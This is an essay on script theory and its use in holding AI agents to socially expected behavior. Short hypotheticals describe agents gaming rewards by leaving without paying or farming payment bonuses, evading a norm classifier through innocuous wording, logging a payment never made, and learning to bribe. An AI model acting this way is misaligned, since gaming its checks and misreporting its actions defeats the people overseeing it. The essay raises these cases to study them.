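# Scripts of everyday activities as a guide to socially expected behavior in AI agents

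## What a script is and how it can constrain an agent

A script is a structured description of how a familiar activity normally goes, such as riding a bus, visiting a dentist or eating at a restaurant. It covers the people who take part, the objects they use, what has to be true before they start, the events in order, and what has changed by the end. The idea comes from work on story understanding at Yale in the 1970s by the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson, who wanted programs to make sense of short texts. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced scripts to account for knowledge about mundane situations, and plans to account for general knowledge about novel ones.

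Scripts have since acquired a second use as a guide for artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions to reach a goal. Such an agent can often reach its goal in a way that people would not accept. For example, an agent sent to a pharmacy for a prescription drug may find that walking out with the box takes fewer steps than queuing and paying. The script for the errand describes the route people expect, so a designer who can hold the agent to it should not have to anticipate every bad shortcut. How well this works depends a good deal on what the script contains and where in the agent's workings it takes effect.

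### The restaurant script

Schank and Abelson's standard example of a script is the restaurant. *Scripts in Memory for Text* (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979) reproduces a version adapted from the pair's 1977 book, *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*. It has five roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier and owner), and its props are tables, a menu, food, a bill, money and a tip. The entry conditions are that the customer is hungry and has money. The script lists 24 events in four scenes. In the first, the customer enters, finds a table and sits down. In the second, the customer reads the menu and orders, and the cook prepares the food. In the third, the waiter brings the food and the customer eats. In the fourth, the waiter brings the bill, and the customer tips the waiter, pays the cashier and leaves. As a result, the customer has less money and is no longer hungry, and the owner has more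 money.

The events in a script form a causal chain, with each one producing the conditions that the next one needs. Schank writes in *Using Knowledge to Understand* that a script takes the point of view of one role, so a program acting as the waiter needs a different script from one acting as the customer, although both describe the same meal. He adds that much of the chain can vary. He considers eating and paying the crucial parts of the restaurant script, and everything else has alternatives, such as taking food from a cafeteria counter instead of ordering from a waiter.

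Variants of a script that recur often enough are called tracks. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of teaching slides on the Yale programs, lists three for the restaurant script. A cafeteria has no waiter or tipping. At a fast-food counter, the customer pays after ordering but before eating, and may eat inside or outside. A fancy restaurant adds a wine list and more courses.

The 1977 book defines a script as a structure that "describes appropriate sequences of events in a particular context", in a passage that Platts quotes at length in *It's in the script*. According to the same passage, scripts do not change much and do not equip anyone for totally novel situations.

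### How SAM filled in a story

Stories leave most of their events out. Someone who reads that John went to a restaurant and ordered lasagna assumes that he sat down and ate, though no sentence mentions either. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, explains that a program cannot get from "entered a restaurant" to ordering or paying by working out one causal link at a time, and that a script supplies the whole chain ready-made. (By then he was already revising the theory in favor of more general memory structures.)

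SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, was the Yale group's program for applying scripts to stories. It translated each sentence into a representation of its meaning that did not depend on the exact wording, then compared the result with key patterns in its stored scripts. When it found a match, it opened that script, assigned the people and things in the sentence to roles and props, predicted which events were likely to follow, and fitted later sentences into the chain. When the story skipped events, SAM filled the gap with the script's default events.

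In one of the stories in *Understanding Connected Text*, John goes to a restaurant and orders a hot dog. The waiter has none, so John asks for a hamburger. It arrives burnt, and he leaves. When asked whether John sat down, SAM answered "Probably". The story doesn't mention anger or a bill, but when asked whether John paid, SAM answered no, because the overdone hamburger had made him angry and he had walked out.

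SAM could manage this because its programmers had written such exits into the restaurant script. An early version ranked the paths through a script by how normal they were, from the default path down to interferences that had a resolution, such as a customer who cannot pay and washes dishes. So a script can include problems, provided somebody anticipated them. Choosing the right script is also difficult. FRUMP, another program of the period, processed a headline about a pope's death shaking the Western Hemisphere and produced a summary that included an earthquake.

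SAM only read stories, but people also act on scripts. As Bower and colleagues describe the theory, a person with a goal picks a script whose normal result matches that goal, tries to bring about the entry conditions, and then carries the script out. An agent could do the same. Where no script fits, it has to plan, and Schank's paper helps explain why planning is socially riskier. His scheme for getting an object that someone else controls includes asking and bargaining, but also stealing, threatening and overpowering, and one of the questions for choosing among them is whether the actor is honest. A customer following the restaurant script doesn't face that choice, because paying is the next event in the script.

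### The script as a partial order

A plain list of events is too rigid for this purpose, since it would count every fast-food customer as a deviant. A partial order does better: it fixes the order of some pairs of events and leaves the other pairs free. Take five events, *enter*, *order*, *eat*, *pay* and *leave*, and write a ≺ b for "a comes before b". Four rules cover both table service and fast food:

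enter ≺ order, order ≺ eat, order ≺ pay, pay ≺ leave

No rule relates *eat* to *pay*. The track settles that pair: table service adds eat ≺ pay, and fast food adds pay ≺ eat.

| Sequence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| enter, order, eat, pay, leave | Satisfies the script (table service) |
| enter, order, pay, eat, leave | Satisfies the script (fast food) |
| enter, order, eat, leave, pay | Violates pay ≺ leave |

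Five events can be arranged in 120 ways, and the four rules allow three of them. The third is *enter, order, pay, leave, eat*, which is a takeaway meal.

Ordering rules alone don't catch a customer who enters, orders, eats and leaves without paying, because *pay* never occurs and so no two events are in the wrong order. To constrain anyone, a script therefore needs a list of required events as well as an ordering. Schank's two crucial parts, eating and paying, are the natural candidates. But John neither ate his burnt hamburger nor paid for it, and many people would side with him. A designer has to either write such exceptions into the script or leave them to the agent's judgment.

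### Agents, policies and rewards

Many of the experiments with scripts use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, sets out the standard terms. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over the long run. For an activity with a clear end, such as a meal, that total is the sum R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where T is the last step.

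A state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, walking to the door is fine after paying but wrong before it, and the room looks the same in both cases, so the state must record which events have already happened. Under the four rules above, only eight such records are possible in this toy case, from "nothing yet" to "all five", but the number grows quickly with longer scripts and more tracks.

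Suppose the agent earns 10 points for eating a meal and loses 1 for every action it takes. Following the table-service sequence takes five actions and yields 5 points, while leaving without paying takes four actions and yields 6. An agent that walks out on the bill has therefore learned correctly, because that policy has the highest reward.

### What people do and what they approve of

"Expected behavior" is ambiguous in any script because it can refer to either of two kinds of norm. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes them. A descriptive norm is what most people do in a situation, and it influences others as evidence of what is sensible there. An injunctive norm is what people approve or disapprove of, and it influences others through the prospect of social sanctions. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve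 of.

One of the study's experiments, on littering, separated the influence of what people do from that of what they approve of. The experimenters either cleaned a hospital parking garage or strewed it with rubbish, and 139 visitors returned to their cars there to find a handbill under the windshield wiper. In the littered garage 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% in the clean one. Disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions, but the evidence of what other people had done differed. A 2021 replication, which FORRT's *Social Norms* describes, again found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering.

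An agent that learned its script from the visitors to the dirty garage would learn to litter. Ordinary scripts contain milder examples of unwanted behavior. When Bower and colleagues asked students to list what people generally do at a lecture, at least a quarter listed daydreaming. Their answer accurately reports a descriptive norm, but no lecturer would want students to be told to follow it.

### Five points at which a script can act

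A designer can use a script to constrain an agent through the training reward, a learned judge, a filter on actions, the instructions, or a check of the finished action sequence.

The reward is the most direct of these. In the example above, 2 extra points for paying would raise the honest sequence to 7 and make it better than walking out. In *Story Shaping* (2023), an agent takes a story as its model and rewards itself for encountering the story's objects and locations and performing its actions, so the reward reflects how it does the task as well as whether it finishes. Sutton and Barto's chapter advises against this, arguing that designers should use rewards to communicate what they want achieved and never how, because an agent rewarded for subgoals may collect them and miss the goal. The restaurant agent, for example, could keep paying in small change and never leave, because each further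 payment gains it 2 points and loses it only 1.

A learned model can replace the hand-written bonus. It is usually a norm classifier, trained to label a described action as socially acceptable or not. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) identifies its main advantage as not needing new demonstrations of good behavior for each task. The classifier can also rate events that no script lists. But adding its ratings to the task reward is awkward, because the two may have different scales and the agent can learn a compromise that is neither acceptable nor able to finish the task. The ratings also often depend on how an action is worded, so an agent could steal a sandwich through actions described innocuously as "pick up the sandwich" and "go outside".

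An action filter removes or down-weights actions before the agent picks one, and leaves the task reward unchanged. The same paper favors a method of this kind, policy shaping, in which a noisy classifier re-ranks the available actions at every step. A filter can also use the partial order itself, blocking *leave* until *pay* has been recorded. A filter that rates each action in isolation is weaker, because the agent could eat, stand up, walk to the door and leave without paying, and each of those actions is acceptable on its own in a restaurant.

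The designer of an agent built on a language model can put the script into the agent's instructions as ordinary text. This needs no further training, and the model can use whatever else it has learned about restaurants to interpret each line. The agent could still follow the wrong track of the script exactly, for example by sitting at a table in a fast-food restaurant and waiting for table service that the restaurant doesn't offer.

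Last, a checker can compare the completed sequence of events with the script and accept or reject it as a whole. It detects omissions and ordering errors that a check of single actions would miss, but too late to prevent them, though someone may still be able to undo the result. If the checker relies on the agent's own log, the agent could record a payment it never made.

### Two tests for the evidence

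Whichever of these a designer chooses, an agent's success in the ordinary course of a familiar activity shows little, because the script already describes it. Two harder tests matter more.

One test is an unforeseen situation, in which something happens that the script has no path for, or no available script covers the activity at all. For example, the card reader is dead, or another diner collapses. An agent passes if it still does what people in that setting would expect of it, which may mean improvising, asking someone or stopping. The test counts only if the case is absent from the scripts and stories that shaped the agent. Inclezan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Restaurant Stories Using an ASP Theory of Intentions*, note that Erik Mueller's script-based system performed well on restaurant stories but could not understand exceptional scenarios. People do cope with situations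 they have never met, and Schank and Abelson, in *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, attribute this to people's access to the mechanisms that underlie scripts. A program that has only the script lacks those mechanisms.

The other test is gaming, which means getting credit for following a script while the activity fails to produce the result people want from it. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and takes them even when doing so loses the game. A restaurant customer who pays with counterfeit notes completes every event in order, but the owner has no more money than before. An agent can game a script without intending to deceive anyone. Other people can also game the script an agent follows. For example, a cashier who learns that an agent always pays the bill when it arrives can write any figure on it.

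The two tests conflict over what counts as an event. If *pay* means only handing cash to a cashier, the agent can't complete the script once the restaurant stops taking cash. If it means anything that somebody might describe as paying, the agent can adapt, but handing over toy coins may also count.

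## Arguments about whether a script says what ought to be done

Holding an agent to a script makes sense only if an activity should go roughly the way it usually goes. The restaurant script describes how meals usually go. The further claim that it sets a standard for how they should go has drawn two kinds of criticism. One is that common practice can be wrong, and the other is that a list of events may leave out most of what people know about restaurants.

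### How norms get into scripts

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), treats a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect them to follow it too. These expectations concern a type of situation, so a person has to recognize the situation before the norm can influence them. In *Shrieking Sirens* (2018), Bicchieri and McNally argue that norms rest on scripts and on schemata, which are stored packages of general knowledge about a kind of person, object or place. For example, the sight of a quiet room full of bookshelves activates a visitor's schema for a library. The activation spreads to whatever the visitor associates with libraries, including the expectation that people keep their voices down, so the visitor doesn't have to look up a rule.

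This account also explains the common mistake of applying a sound script to the wrong situation. A guest who treats dinner at a friend's house as a restaurant meal will offer to pay at the end, and the host will probably take offense.

In *Scripts and Social Cognition*, Eickers (2023) makes norms part of the definition of scripts, which are "normative, context-sensitive, nested knowledge structures" that guide action. A customer can get bread by asking a baker, but not by asking a stranger who is carrying a loaf. The customer knows this without a theory of the baker's beliefs and desires, because the script for buying bread covers what each of them is supposed to do. Scripts also combine, so someone who knows how people buy bread and how angry customers behave can cope with an angry customer in a bakery without ever having met one.

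A script can even be specific to one person. In Eickers's example, parents teach a general script of hugging people who are sad and crying, but a friend doesn't want hugs when grieving. Anyone who has learned this about the friend updates the script for that friend alone. This seems right as a description of tactful people, but it creates a problem for designers. The more a script is adjusted to the situation, the person and the culture, the closer "follow the script" gets to "do whatever is appropriate here", which nobody can use to check an agent's behavior.

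### Strong and weak scripts

How much a script can constrain behavior depends partly on whether it is strong or weak, a distinction Abelson drew in 1981. A strong script fixes the order of events, while a weak script only covers what typically belongs to the occasion. EBSCO's *Script Theory* gives a restaurant meal as an example of a strong script and a child's birthday party as an example of a weak one. The children can play games, eat cake and paint faces in any of the six possible orders, whereas the restaurant rules given earlier exclude almost every ordering.

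Many activities combine steps that must happen in order with requirements that apply throughout. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* (Albarracin, Constant and colleagues, 2021) uses the library as an example. A reader has to register a book at the front desk before leaving with it, which is a strong element, but should also be silent, which is not a step in the sequence. A checker can test the first requirement with a single ordering rule, register ≺ leave. For the second, it has to check a condition at every step, and someone has to decide whether a whisper or a crying baby breaks it.

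The ordering rules in a strong script also differ in why people follow them. Customers order before they eat mainly because the kitchen hasn't cooked the food yet. They pay before they leave only because other people insist on it. The two rules look alike when written as order ≺ eat and pay ≺ leave, but only the second is a norm, and it is the one an agent can easily break. Albarracin and colleagues mention another such norm, that guests in most expensive restaurants should not sit down until the host tells them to, although nothing physically stops them.

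### The usual step and the right step

Scripts contain norms in the sense that people who share a script hold each other to parts of it, but it doesn't follow that an agent ought to do what the script contains. Bicchieri describes a culture in which many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and people tolerate it. Suppose 90 of every 100 applicants for a building permit there tuck a banknote into the form. A script compiled from their visits will contain the events *fill in form*, *add banknote*, *hand over form* and *receive permit*. An agent that follows it will bribe the official, which is wrong even though most applicants do it.

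An uncommon step can also be the right one. *Social Practices* (Dignum, 2022) gives the example of Fred, who normally takes the children to school on his way to work, while his wife Sonja picks up a colleague and drives in a different direction. One morning Fred has an important presentation, so Sonja takes the children to give him more time and peace of mind. This may not be the cheapest arrangement, but Dignum considers it the best overall.

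Suppose Sonja does this on one school morning in 200. A designer might try to clean up scripts by keeping only the events that occur with at least some frequency *t*. But no value of *t* can both remove the bribe, which requires *t* to be above 0.9, and keep Sonja's school run, which requires *t* to be at most 0.005.

A defender of scripts could answer that these descriptions of the situation are too general. When one parent has a big day at work, it may be quite usual for the other to take over, so a context-sensitive script would include Sonja's detour. But adding context also makes the bribe look better, because probably more than 90% of applicants pay when they face an official known to take money.

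It helps more to count how many people approve of a behavior (the injunctive norm) than how often it happens. But approval is hard to measure in this case, because the people who condemn bribery also tolerate it. Their reactions to a bribe would suggest that they don't mind, even if they said in private that they do. Asking how a permit application "normally" goes wouldn't settle the matter either, since experiments have found that people tend to mix up what is usual with what is good.

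Approval can also be misplaced. Eickers cites the norm "boys don't cry", which might lead someone to soothe a crying woman and scorn a crying man. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025) describes scripts that benefit people who already hold power but not others who live under them. Even a crime such as bank robbery has a script, with roles and a proper order of events.

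In most errands, what people usually do is also what others approve of and what is right. Queuing, paying and returning library books are examples. A designer loses little by treating the three as the same thing in these cases, but a script does not mark the cases where they differ.

### What a list of events leaves out

Another criticism is that scripts are a poor form of knowledge, even where the customs they describe are fine. Dreyfus (1992), a philosopher and critic of AI research, argued this in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He granted that much social activity is stereotyped, and that one could write rules for a restaurant game just as Monopoly has rules for a simplified property market. But he denied that a program with such rules understands going to a restaurant. A programmer can add the normal breakdowns, such as a dish that has run out or an error in the bill, but the jukebox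 may also be too noisy, or there may be too many flies on the counter. People cope with these problems too, because when they eat out they use everything else they know about entering buildings, getting things they want and dealing with other people.

Dreyfus proposed questions about an ordinary restaurant story to show how much was missing. Did the waitress wear clothes when she came to the table? Did she walk forward or backward? Did the customer eat with his mouth or his ear? He argued that if a program couldn't answer these, its correct answers to harder questions were tricks or lucky guesses.

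Schank handled unexpected events by relying on the fact that stories usually mention them explicitly, so a program can notice them. Dreyfus replied that the program then depends on the story's author, who has already judged which events were disruptive enough to mention. This objection is stronger against an agent that acts than against a program that reads, because no author has picked out the important events for the agent. It has to solve the problem of relevance itself, for example by working out that smoke from a restaurant's kitchen matters and the color of the napkins doesn't.

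Even naming an event involves a judgment of this sort. Schank's programs described stories with a small set of primitive acts, including PTRANS, a change in an object's physical location. Dreyfus asked whether a person standing still in a moving elevator on a moving ocean liner is performing a PTRANS, and observed that the answer depends on why one is asking. A designer has the same difficulty deciding whether cash left on a table counts as *pay*.

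### The Chinese room

The best-known attack on Schank's work came from another philosopher, Searle (1980), whose *Minds, Brains, and Programs* starts from a story much like the one about John's burnt hamburger. Schank's programs could answer no, as people would, when asked whether the customer ate the hamburger. Searle argued against the further claim that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand it.

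John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules, no one could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he would not understand any Chinese. Since he is doing everything the program does, he concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding.

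One common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. Philosophers disagree about whether this answer succeeds.

Searle's Chinese room argument matters less for constraining an agent than its fame suggests. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so his conclusion is compatible with an agent that behaves impeccably in every restaurant. The argument would bear on whether such an agent deserves credit for behaving well. Dreyfus's criticism matters more in practice because it implies that the agent will get things wrong that any diner gets right.

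### Which script applies

An agent has to pick a script before it can follow one. Albarracin and colleagues quote Abelson's three conditions for scripted behavior: the person must have a stable representation of the script, a context must evoke it, and the person must then enter it. Abelson thought the third was critical because it is where knowledge turns into behavior.

Dreyfus argued that Schank had no account of how anyone chooses the right script. People also enter restaurants to look for a job, repair equipment, collect signatures for a petition, buy cigarettes or hide from the police. An agent that delivers a parcel to a restaurant and then waits for a table has chosen the wrong script. Schank had suggested marking the restaurant script so that it could not form part of a delivery script, but a programmer would need a similar mark for each of these other purposes.

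Often no single script is the right one. McShane, English and Nirenburg (2022), in *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a person can be cooking dinner while talking about a new lawn mower, grabbing the phone and training the dog not to jump on the counter. Scripts that run at the same time may also conflict. When someone's phone rings in a library, the phone script requires answering it, while the library script requires keeping quiet. Most people silence the phone or take it outside, but a designer who wrote the two scripts separately would have had no reason to include that rule in either.

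The people who annotate a text partly decide where one script ends and the next begins. *Graph-Based Decoding for Event Sequencing and Coreference Resolution* (2018) describes a task in which a program has to recover how people grouped the events in a text. In one example, the annotators placed a killing in an "Attack" script and a jailing in a "Judicial Process" script, and recorded no link between them, even though the jailing was punishment for the killing.

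### Smaller parts and looser defaults

Schank himself came to think the whole script was the wrong unit of memory. In *Dynamic Memory* (1982) he broke scripts into scenes that several activities can share. For instance, visits to a doctor, a dentist and a lawyer all include a waiting room, so it need not be stored three times. Memory organization packets, or MOPs, which Schank had presented in his 1980 paper, link the scenes that an activity needs. The book also gives failed expectations a central role in learning. When something unexpected happens, the person stores the failure with the structure that produced the expectation, and a similar failure later brings it to mind. A diner asked to pay straight after ordering is surprised the first time, but expects it after visiting a few such restaurants.

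An agent that revises its memory when its expectations fail can cope better where it has no complete script. For example, it can apply what it learned at the dentist's to a first appointment with a lawyer. But failed expectations mainly teach an agent what happens, rather than what ought to happen. When an official first asks an honest applicant for a bribe, the applicant's expectation also fails, and an agent that learns this way will come to expect bribes.

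McShane and colleagues try to avoid the question of which script an agent is in. Their agents use scriptlets, which are compact pieces of knowledge that often cover a single pair of moves. In the scriptlet for a yes-no question, one person asks and the other by default answers, in words or with a gesture, but may also do something else, such as laugh or ask for clarification. Scriptlets inherit expectations from more general scriptlets and narrow them. A listener can normally do nothing after an ordinary remark, but the scriptlet for requests for information drops that option because ignoring a question would be odd. The same scriptlet works in a kitchen or a hospital, and designers can combine several into a longer script.

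A scriptlet in which the bill arrives and the customer pays is enough for an ordinary meal. But if the waiter forgets the bill, nothing triggers the payment, and a customer who follows only such pairs could leave without violating any of them. The older rule that paying comes before leaving (pay ≺ leave) covers that case, as long as *pay* is a required event. Scriptlets therefore make it easier for an agent to act without choosing a script, but the agent still needs the longer structure for obligations that span a whole activity.

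Neither proposal has much to do with the gap between the usual and the right. Work on social practices comes closer. The term comes from sociology, where it refers to accepted ways of doing things that people share and repeat until they become routine. Cranefield and Dignum (2019), in *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems*, wanted a middle way between fixed protocols, which are too brittle for daily life with people, and deliberation from scratch, which leaves too much to consider at every step. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the notions that such an agent reasons with.) Their example is a simulated care robot that helps a disabled man through his morning. The plan for the morning has this form:

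γ₁φ₁ ; (γ₂φ₂ & γ₃φ₃) ; γ₄φ₄

Each φ is a state to bring about, and each γ stands for any sequence of actions that contributes to it. First the man has to be awake (φ₁). Then he needs to have his coffee (φ₂) and his pills (φ₃), in either order, and after that some mental stimulation (φ₄), usually by having the robot read him the newspaper. The robot may wake him by opening the curtains or by making a loud noise, because the plan specifies only the result.

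Specifying only results would permit too much, because the robot's stored methods for waking the man include shaking him, and cold coffee satisfies φ₂ as well as hot coffee does. Cranefield and Dignum therefore supplement the plan with norms, such as asking the man whether he wants coffee before making it, and with an account of what actions mean to the people involved. For example, reading the newspaper together counts as entertaining the man, and he might take cold coffee as a sign that the robot has no interest in his well-being.

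Dignum describes social practices as flexible scripts, in which the usual course is a default that people can reconsider. Someone who normally drives to work will think again in exceptionally bad weather and perhaps take the train or stay at home. The practice informs this decision but does not force the default. He also argues that ordinary scripts lack the social meaning that practices attach to actions. For example, a student who asks a question during a difficult lecture can show interest and effort, and may get more support from the lecturer later.

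The two earlier examples differ once the description includes purposes and meanings. The school run is meant to get the children to school, and Sonja's detour does that while also helping Fred. A building permit exists so that somebody checks the building, and a bribe can defeat that purpose. But Dignum takes practices as given and fixed for simplicity, so in effect the designer decides what they are for, and a corrupt official might describe the purpose of the permit office differently.

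### Which objections reach learned scripts

Most of these objections began as criticisms of scripts that people wrote by hand. A language model learns how restaurants work by learning to predict an enormous quantity of text, without anyone listing the events. The objections apply very differently to knowledge learned this way.

Dreyfus's complaint about missing background is a serious objection to hand-written scripts, but a weak one to language models. Current models can easily answer the questions about the waitress and suggest something sensible to do about the flies. As recently as 2022, McShane and colleagues argued that machine learning that works on words instead of meanings, including deep learning, would not lead to human-like language processing. That claim is now hard to defend, at least for conversation about everyday life.

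The boundary problem also mostly affects hand-written scripts. *Graph-Based Decoding for Event Sequencing and Coreference Resolution* notes that statistical models avoid it by assigning probabilities to events. A language model likewise never has to specify which script it is in, but it still has to choose what to do when the phone rings in the library. Its training data probably includes many descriptions of how people handle that, so common conflicts between scripts should be easier for it than rare ones.

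Relevance is a harder case because models learn from text in which writers have already partly selected what is relevant, as in Schank's stories. An agent in a real dining room perceives the smoke, the flies and the napkins all at once, and must decide for itself which are relevant.

Dreyfus accepted that learning systems remove the need to write down everything people know. But he thought a learner would generalize as people do only if it shared enough of human concerns and human structure, which he considered at least as unlikely as programming common sense by hand. Language models learn from what people have written about their concerns, an approach he did not discuss in this argument, and how well they generalize from it has to be tested by experiment. He also worried that reinforcement learning requires the programmer to supply a rule for how good each step is, and that no objective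 rule exists for ordinary human conduct. The same problem arises when a script is turned into a reward, because someone has to decide how many points each step earns, such as the 2 points for paying.

Searle's Chinese room argument applies equally to the scripts in Schank's programs and to those in a language model. Searle wrote that nothing in his argument depended on the details of Schank's programs, so anyone convinced by it should also deny that a language model understands. People who only need an agent to do the right thing, such as pay a restaurant bill, can set the argument aside in both cases.

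The difference between what people usually do and what they ought to do is, if anything, more of a problem when a model learns the script than when a person writes it. A person writing a script for permit applications can leave out the bribe, but a model trained on accounts of how people get permits learns the bribe along with the other steps. The model is also trained on a great deal of text that condemns bribery, so it can probably explain both how much to pay and why paying is wrong. Whether it offers a bribe when it applies for a permit depends on its later training and its instructions.

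## Experiments on how people use scripts and learn norms

The claim that scripts carry norms is partly about human psychology, so experiments can test it. Some examine how adults use the scripts they already have when they read and remember stories. Others examine how children who watch somebody do something come to think everybody should do it that way.

### How far people agree on a script

Designers can use a restaurant script to hold an agent to expected behavior only if people have similar scripts. Bower and colleagues tested whether they do by asking students to write scripts. Their first instructions asked for a completely ordinary, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, but the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. With clearer instructions, 161 Stanford undergraduates each listed about 20 actions that people generally perform in one of five activities,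 such as shopping for groceries or eating at a fancy restaurant.

The lists overlapped heavily. The 33 students who described the restaurant mentioned 730 actions between them, and only four of these came from one student alone. The researchers also split each group in half and compared how often the two halves mentioned each action. The correlations ranged from 0.80 for the doctor to 0.88 for the restaurant, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

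People agreed most on a small core of actions, which for the restaurant were being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Tipping fell outside this core, so an agent held only to the core would pay the bill without tipping. People can also follow rules that they never think to list. None of the lists that Bower and colleagues compiled covered when a diner may sit down at a stranger's table, and they point out that traditional Japanese people rarely think to mention taking off their shoes before entering a Japanese restaurant.

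Students also agreed on how activities divide into parts. Thirty of them read ten stories and marked where each part ended, with no hint about how many parts to expect. In a restaurant story, 20 of the 30 put a boundary after the customer sat down, but only one did so after the waitress handed him the menu.

Some of this knowledge develops early. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Katherine Nelson, which Bower and colleagues mention, preschoolers used dolls to act out what goes on in a restaurant. Such play raises a problem that Bower and colleagues thought script theory had not solved. People who pretend to eat out keep some parts of the script and drop others, since nobody expects the food to be hot or the money to be real. An agent trained in a simulated restaurant has to make the opposite adjustment when it starts work in a real one.

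### Filling gaps and restoring the order

Like the story program SAM, people fill in steps that a story leaves out, and afterwards they often can't tell which steps they supplied. In one experiment by Bower and colleagues, 18 students read 18 stories of about eight lines each and wrote down what they remembered 20 minutes later. When a student had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the recalled actions belonged to the script but had not been in the story. This rose to 31% when the student had read two stories based on the same script, such as one about a doctor and one about a dentist.

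A recognition test with 45 other students had similar results. They rated each sentence from 1 (sure they had not read it) to 7 (sure they had). Actions from the stories averaged 5.46, script actions that the story had skipped 3.91, and plausible but false statements 1.71. The average for skipped actions rose to 4.81 among stories that shared their script with two others. *Memory for scripts in young and older adults* cites two further studies, from 1979 and 1980, as also showing false memories of typical actions. By 1985, when Abbott, Black and Smith published *The Representation of Scripts in Memory*, researchers took it as known that readers use scripts to fill gaps, and were studying the pattern of their inferences.

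People also remember events as closer to their usual order than they were. Bower and colleagues gave 12 students decks of cards, each with the 12 actions of an activity in a fixed order, and later had them rebuild the order from shuffled cards. An early version of the experiment failed because the researchers had scrambled the activities completely, and the students remembered that everything was "all mixed up" and mixed it up again. In the version that worked, at most four cards in a deck were out of place. Students put 50% of the normally placed actions in exactly the position where they had seen them, but only 18% of the misplaced ones. For activities with no usual order, such as the acts at a circus, they placed 30% correctly. On average, students moved the misplaced cards about 48% of the way back to their usual position in the script.

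These were small experiments on stories about people, but they suggest that relying on human memory to check an agent is risky. A supervisor who reads that an agent entered a pharmacy, collected a prescription and left may later remember that it paid. A supervisor who reads that the agent left and then came back to pay may remember that it paid before leaving. Supervisors should therefore work from a written record.

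### What people remember when a script is blocked

Something often goes wrong during a familiar activity. Schank and Abelson distinguished three kinds of interruption. In an obstacle, something needed for the next step is missing, as when a diner can't read a French menu. In an error, a step has the wrong result, as when the waitress brings a hot dog instead of a hamburger. A distraction gives the person a new goal, as when a waiter spills soup on a customer, who then has to go and clean up.

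Bower and colleagues put three interruptions (an obstacle, an error and a distraction) into each of six stories, along with irrelevant remarks such as what the print on the menu looked like. About ten minutes after reading the stories, 24 students recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the ordinary script actions and 32% of the irrelevant remarks. They recalled 60% of the obstacles, 56% of the distractions and 42% of the errors. Recall of errors was not reliably better than recall of ordinary actions. The researchers were unsure whether the ranking of the three kinds of interruption would hold for other stories.

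People evidently notice when a script is blocked. According to the theory, they also repair it, by asking the waiter to translate the menu or by ordering the hamburger again, and everyday experience supports this. But the students in this experiment only read about interruptions, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well people improvise, and even weaker evidence about whether an agent that has learned the same script would improvise.

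### Children who object when others do it differently

Protest is one way to tell whether a child has learned an injunctive norm or only a descriptive one, because a child who merely expects an action has no reason to correct someone who does something else. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) used this test with German two- and three-year-olds, 24 of each age in the first study.

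An adult showed each child a game called "daxing", in which the player pushes a block across a board with a wooden bat until it drops into a gutter. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet named Max announced that he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control condition Max did the same thing, but the adult had presented pushing and tilting as equally good options and not named a game. When Max was supposed to be daxing, three-year-olds often told him that it didn't go like that. They rarely did so in the control condition. Two-year-olds also objected more during the game, but mostly with commands such as "Take the stick!" Rakoczy and colleagues treat a command as more ambiguous evidence, since it may express only a preference.

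In a follow-up, three-year-olds learned a game played with building blocks, and Max then used the blocks to build something. The conditions differed only in what Max said. The children objected if he had said he was joining the game, but hardly ever if he had said he would rather build. So they held him to the rules only once he had entered the activity, much as Abelson thought that a script governs what people do only after they enter it.

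The adults in these studies had explained the rules or at least marked one action as wrong. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011) removed the normative language, and *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) removed nearly every other cue. In the 2016 paper's second experiment, 48 three-year-olds saw an adult pull junk out of a trash bag, laugh at it and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. Max then got the same result in a different way.

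The adult either showed the action to the child, performed it on purpose while the child happened to be watching, or did it by accident and said "Oops!" Each child had four chances to protest.

| What the child saw | Average protests out of 4, tools from the adult's own bag | Average protests out of 4, junk from a trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| The adult demonstrated the action to the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
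| A stranger did it on purpose nearby | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| A stranger did it by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Some children had evidently inferred a rule from a single action that followed no rule, which Schmidt and colleagues call "promiscuous normativity". But even after a deliberate demonstration with junk, children raised no objection to Max's version about three times out of four. The researchers suggest that some were too shy to object. They also accept that children can't treat every intentional action as a norm, and limit their conclusion to arbitrary actions with no obvious purpose. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover most events in a restaurant script, which do have an obvious purpose.

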